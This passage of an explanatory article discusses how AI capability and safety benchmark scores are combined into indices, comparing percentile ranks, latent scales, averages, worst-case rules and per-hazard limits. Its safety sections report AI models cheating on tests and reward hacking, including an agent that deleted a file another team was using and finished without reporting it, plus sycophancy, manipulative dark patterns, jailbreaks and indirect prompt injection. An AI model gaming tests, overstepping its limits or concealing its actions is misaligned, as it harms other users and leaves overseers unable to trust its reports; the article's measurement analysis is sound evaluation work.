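Kaplan published those figures in response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so it doesn't reflect what that stage adds.

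oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI values of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which is better, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149. According to oaoage, Kaplan also argues that developers could change the loss figure by altering how they train or evaluate, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. He recommends combining several measures.

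For this use, an index has to show how much models improved, which percentile ranks do not. The AECI is better suited, but outsiders cannot check it without the internal results.

### Whether equal distances mean anything

Latent scales appear to solve the problem Donner raised about percentile ranks, because their units are meant to be equal. Epoch says that a 10-point gain in ECI should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes that any measure of AI capability has this property. Lewis argues that benchmark results and similar measures are related to capability but distinct from it, so their units may stretch or compress the true differences in capability.

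The logistic formula itself gives a reason to take this objection seriously. Replace every capability and difficulty with its exponential, so that C becomes e^C and D becomes e^D. The formula then changes to:

score = (e^C)^a / ((e^C)^a + (e^D)^a)

The new scale predicts the same scores as the original, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right. On the original scale, GPT-4.5 is roughly halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the new one, the three models are at 5.0, 8.1 and 14.2, so the second step is almost twice the first. Whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on which scale the builder picks.

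The data don't determine the shape of the curve either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). But the two shapes imply different distances between models near the ends.

There are two replies to Lewis's objection. First, the logistic scale is a convention, as decibels are for sound, but it has a definite meaning because each additional unit multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. Second, and more important for a ranking, exponentiating the capabilities cannot change the models' order, because the method estimates one capability per model and never averages the transformed values. By contrast, squaring percentile ranks before averaging them could reverse the order of two models. The objection therefore counts much more against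 claims about the size or speed of progress than against a ranking.

Epoch also acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. Any average has this problem to some extent. A latent scale can make it worse, because a benchmark that measures an unusual skill looks like a poor measure of general capability, and the fit may give its results little weight, as if they were noise. If a builder considers an unusual skill important, a fixed weight for it would be safer.

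The single scale also hides differences between developers' models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that two dimensions explained most of the variation. Its author called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

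Epoch responds by publishing separate indices for areas such as mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The separate scores help people who need one particular skill, but they are less certain because they rest on fewer benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests extending the method to several dimensions, but the builder would again have to decide how to weight those dimensions to produce a single ranking.

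The choice of benchmarks also affects a latent scale. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the fit, even though no model has answered any new questions.

### How much the choice of method changes a ranking

The five-model table exaggerates the differences between methods, because it has few benchmarks and one very uneven result. Shanghai AI Lab's general capability results give a more realistic comparison. They cover 18 models on 11 benchmarks, with no missing scores. Three of the models appear both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 21 entries. The table below applies five methods to those scores and shows the seven leading entries.

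| | Plain mean | Min-max | Z-score | Log-odds | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 78.9 | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.2 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.54 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.9 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 79.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.7 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.5 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.20 | 68.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 73.8 |
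| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.7 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 68.0 |

The first four places are the same under every method. Across all 21 entries, any two methods order at most six of the 210 pairs differently, and no entry moves by more than two places. Min-max and z-scores give identical rankings. The average percentile and the plain mean order only two pairs differently.

One of those pairs is Qwen3-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet. Qwen leads by 21 points on MATH-500 and 27 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Claude leads by 6 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test where all the scores lie within 19 points of each other. Min-max, z-scores and percentile ranks all magnify that small lead. The plain mean doesn't, and it favours Qwen. Log-odds also favour Qwen, partly because its 97.8% on MATH-500 is so close to the maximum.

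The choice of models in the reference set matters more at the top of this table than the choice of method. If the set contains only the seven leading entries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtakes Gemini 2.5 Flash for third place under the average percentile, min-max and z-scores. Gemini stays third under the plain mean and the log-odds, which don't depend on the other models.

The method can matter a great deal when there are fewer benchmarks and the scores are closer. Among the five leading models from HELM Long Context, GPT-4.1 mini comes second on the mean score and last on the average percentile, while Llama 4 Maverick does the opposite. An index builder can calculate the ranking with several methods in a few minutes, and should present models as tied if their scores are close and their order depends on the method.

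## Combining safety tests into an index

People use a capability index mainly to find out which model is better. Someone deciding whether to release or deploy a model also needs to know whether it fails too often to be acceptable. A percentile rank can't show that, because it only compares the model with others.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Claude 4.7 Opus did so in 9.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. Claude 4.7 Opus has a percentile rank of 87.5 among these four, although it cheated in about one of every 11 runs. All four models would keep their ranks if they all cheated half as often, or five times as often, so percentile ranks don't show changes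 in safety across a whole field, just as they don't show progress in capability.

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and how many chances there are to fail. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. The rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 95% chance with Neon. Real attackers can learn from their failures, so the true figures may be higher. Even a rough estimate like this can't be made from the models' percentile ranks.

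### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The tracker also measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A model's cheating rate is the average over 25 such scenarios.

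The table shows five of the 20 models. Some of the rates come from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. The percentile ranks use these five models as the reference set and reverse the order, so the model that cheats least ranks highest.

| | Cheating rate (%) | Gap to the next model (points) | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | 3.3 | 90 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 70 |
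| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 | 42.9 | 50 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 | 11.9 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | – | 10 |

The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 is 13 times as large as the gap between the first two models, but percentile ranking turns both into 20 points. Min-max normalisation would at least keep that proportion. With percentile ranks, Neon could start cheating in half of all runs and keep its percentile rank of 50, and Gemini 3.8 Flash could cut its cheating rate from 62.8% to 51% without improving its rank.

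The small gaps in cheating rates are also uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2. That interval almost reaches the rates of the models above and below. Neon's rate, however, is clearly lower than Grok's.

Ranking all 20 models doesn't solve the problem. In the published order, GPT-6.2 Astra is first, Fable 5.2 is joint fifth, Grok 4.7 is 19th and Gemini 3.8 Flash is last. Their percentile ranks would be 97.5, 75, 7.5 and 2.5. The 3.3-point gap between Astra and Fable would become 22.5 percentile points, while the 11.9-point gap between Grok and Flash would become only 5.

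### How an average can hide a severe hazard

In a capability index, strength in mathematics can often reasonably offset weakness in coding. Safety is different because refusing to write hate speech does not reduce the harm from helping with a biological weapon.

Suppose ten models take tests for five hazards. Model J has the lowest failure rate on four of them and the highest on the fifth, biological weapons. Model K has the third-lowest rate on all five.

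| | Each of the other four hazards | Biological weapons | Mean failure rate | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 0.1% | 40% | 8.1% | 77 |
| Model K | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 75 |

The average percentile ranks J first, and would do so whether J failed the biological test 40% of the time or only slightly more often than the next-worst model, because last place gets the same percentile either way. The mean failure rate ranks K first, but it can also hide J's failures on the biological test if the index covers enough hazards. With 24 hazards, and J still failing only 0.1% of the time on every test but the biological one, J's mean would fall to 1.8% and it would rank ahead of K.

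Real models also have uneven results. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, much more often than the best models. But two of them, Argon and Carbon, did best on indirect prompt injection, a test in which attackers hide instructions in content that an agent reads. Attacks succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An average of the two tests would not suit a company worried about hostile web pages or one that leaves agents to work unsupervised.

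Stanford HAI reports studies in which techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A developer that trains a model to score well on an averaged index could therefore reduce one hazard while increasing another.

The same thing can happen within a single hazard. A model that cheated every time in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2's. The model would be useless to a user whose work resembles that scenario. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, so readers can check for this.

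### Using the worst result or a limit for each hazard

One alternative is a worst-case rule, which scores a model by its result on the hazard where it does worst. Model J would get 40% and model K 2%, and better results on other hazards would not change these scores.

A worst-case rule, which scores a model by its highest failure rate, works only if equal failure rates on different hazards are about equally serious. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rates are 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (steering users manipulatively). The rule would score the model on dark patterns, but a much lower rate of helping with biological weapons could matter far more.

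Converting the rates to percentile ranks before taking the worst one would put them on a common scale, but it would bring back the original problem, because each test has to rank some model last even if all the models are safe.

A worst-case rule also penalises models that have taken more tests, because each new test is another chance of a bad result. Gray Swan has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon. The rule should use only tests that every model has taken. Otherwise, developers will have a reason to avoid some tests.

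Another option is to set a separate limit for each hazard and require a model to meet all of them. The table applies three invented limits to Gray Swan's results.

| | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2% | 3% | 5% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | Meets all three |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | Misses two |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | Misses all three |

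Separate limits allow for differences in severity and show developers what they have to fix. The number of models that pass rises or falls as the whole field improves or gets worse.

The main weakness is that a small difference can decide the outcome. GPT-6.2 Astra meets the biological limit by 0.1 points, a margin that could easily be luck. A cautious builder would require the upper end of each model's confidence interval to be below the limit. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 would fail a 5% limit on cheating, because its interval extends to 7.8%.

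Showing that a model meets a very low limit on its failure rate takes many trials. If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Limits don't rank the models that pass. An index builder can rank the passing models by capability, or by how far they are below each limit, and list the failing models separately with the hazards on which they failed.

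### What AILuminate measures

MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, publishes AILuminate, a family of safety tests that combines absolute and relative scores. The main test sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of AI models classifies each response by whether it breaks the rules. The overall grade depends on the share of responses that break the rules across all prompts, and each hazard also gets its own grade.

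According to *AILuminate* (2025), the technical report on version 1.0, only the top grade has an absolute limit. The other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference score. To set the reference, the benchmark takes the two best-scoring models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores.

The last column of the table below gives the limits in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of how well systems resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards).

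| Grade | Violating responses | Limits in the jailbreak draft |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | Over 46.3% |

The limits in the draft imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system that gave a violating response to one prompt in five would be graded "Good", though few buyers would expect the word to allow that rate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade means low risk compared with accessible models, not that a system is free of risk. Of the 15 systems in its English results for version 1.0, none was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

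These grades can change without any change in the system. Suppose a system and the reference both have a violation rate of 1%, which earns the system a grade of Good. If better small models bring the reference rate down to 0.5%, the system's grade drops to Fair. *AILuminate* presents this as an advantage because it raises expectations over time. A reader comparing grades from different years would need the underlying violation rates.

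Dividing by a reference still has two advantages over percentile ranks. It preserves proportions, so a system with twice as many violations gets twice the ratio. And since every system's count is divided by the same number, adding a system can't reverse the order of two others, although it can change their grades if the new system becomes part of the reference.

The shared reference also shows the effect of jailbreaks. MLCommons graded 39 systems on the same scale with and without attacks. Under attack, 35 got a lower grade, and six of those fell by two grades. Ranking the systems separately on each test would have hidden this general decline.

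The overall grade allows a low violation rate on one hazard to offset a high rate on another. Suppose a system has no violations in 11 categories and a rate of 12% in the twelfth. If each category has the same number of prompts, its overall rate is 1%. With a reference rate of 1% overall and in each category, the system would be graded Good overall and Poor on the twelfth hazard. Readers would see the problem only if they checked the separate hazard grades. MLCommons (2026) plans to offer an AILuminate Risk Label as part of an assurance programme, so it will matter whether the label shows the hazard grades as well as the overall grade.

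Mistakes by the AI judges affect both kinds of grade. *AILuminate* says that its judges often flag safe responses as violations, but that this matters less for relative grades because the reference has the same bias. However, the shared bias only partly cancels out. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, a system with a true violation rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of about 1.5%, and a reference with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 2%. The ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the grade would drop from Very Good to Good. A perfect system would have a measured rate of 1%, so no system could be expected to reach Excellent.

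The tests are changing slowly. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its benchmark page still listed the draft.

### Other safety indices

HELM Safety, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in November 2024, reports the plain mean of a model's scores on five tests. The tests cover risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. A model's score is absolute in the sense that it doesn't depend on which other models took the tests, but HELM Safety sets no level that counts as safe. Averaging also lets high scores on some tests offset a low score on another. A model that scores 0.99 on four tests and 0.60 on the fifth averages 0.91, the same as one that scores 0.91 on all five.

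The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies rather than models in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts give each company letter grades in several areas, using evidence about its policies and practices. For example, the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight companies test for dangerous abilities. It reports that Anthropic tested the version of its model that it released but did not test for chemical risks.

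The grades are absolute in form, since no formula ties one company's grade to the others'. In practice, experts who review eight companies side by side may judge each one partly by comparison. The overall grade also hides large differences between areas. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, but its grades included an A− for governance and a D for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

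Gray Swan reports each hazard separately, with no overall score. A good result on one hazard therefore can't offset a poor result on another, but readers have to decide how much each of the 17 benchmarks matters to them.

### When relative safety scores are useful

There is a reasonable case for relative scores. For many hazards, nobody has agreed on a safe failure rate, so any limit an index builder picks will be partly arbitrary. A relative score doesn't imply that an agreed limit exists.

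The raw rates can also be hard to interpret. Evaluators often write scenarios to tempt an agent into cheating, so a rate of 4.1% in a test doesn't mean the agent will cheat in 4.1% of ordinary tasks. If a company runs 10,000 tasks a day and can investigate 50 incidents, it can tolerate a rate of 0.5% in real use, but it doesn't know what test rate corresponds to that. The models' ranking may carry over to real use better than the rates do, though an index builder would need evidence from real use to show it.

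A relative score is useful to a buyer who will use one of the available models regardless and wants the safest. It is much less useful to a company or regulator that could decide none of them should be released.

A public ranking gives developers a reason to improve, whether it uses percentile ranks or failure rates. But a model's percentile rank improves only when it overtakes another model, while failure rates also show the progress of a model that remains in last place.

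When an absolute limit is hard to justify, a fixed baseline is often a good compromise. A builder could report that a model fails half as often as a named older model did on the same test. Readers would still have to decide whether the older model was safe enough, but later releases would not change the comparison.

### Comparing models with human experts

A percentile can be clearer if the reference set consists of people. The best-known example in AI safety is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test and did better than 94% of the experts.

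A percentile rank among experts tells a non-specialist more than the raw score does. A score of 43.8% sounds poor until one knows that most experts scored lower. New models also can't change the percentile. A high score on such a test is a warning, so an index builder has to reverse it before including it in a safety score.

The percentile depends on which experts took the test and under what conditions. If virologists had answered questions outside their specialities, they would probably have scored lower, and o3's percentile would have been even higher. More time or higher pay might have had the opposite effect. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam halved when the comparison group changed, and there were far fewer virologists than law graduates in the comparison groups.

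A small group of experts also leaves a wide margin of error. If a model beats 38 of 40 experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar experts it would beat runs from about 84% to 99%. That interval accounts only for the choice of experts, and a different set of questions could also change the result.

Experts may also be the wrong comparison for some risks. Some of the tests that the Future of Life Institute lists for Anthropic are meant to show whether a model could help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of producing a biological threat. To find out, researchers need to compare beginners who use the model with beginners who don't. A model that beats most virologists on written questions might be less help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory than a model that only matches a mediocre virologist.

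A percentile among experts can't distinguish between models that outscore every expert in the group. Any frozen reference set has this limit, so the builder should publish the raw score next to the percentile. The builder also should not average a percentile among experts with percentile ranks among AI models, for the same reason that GPT-4's results on different exams should not be averaged.
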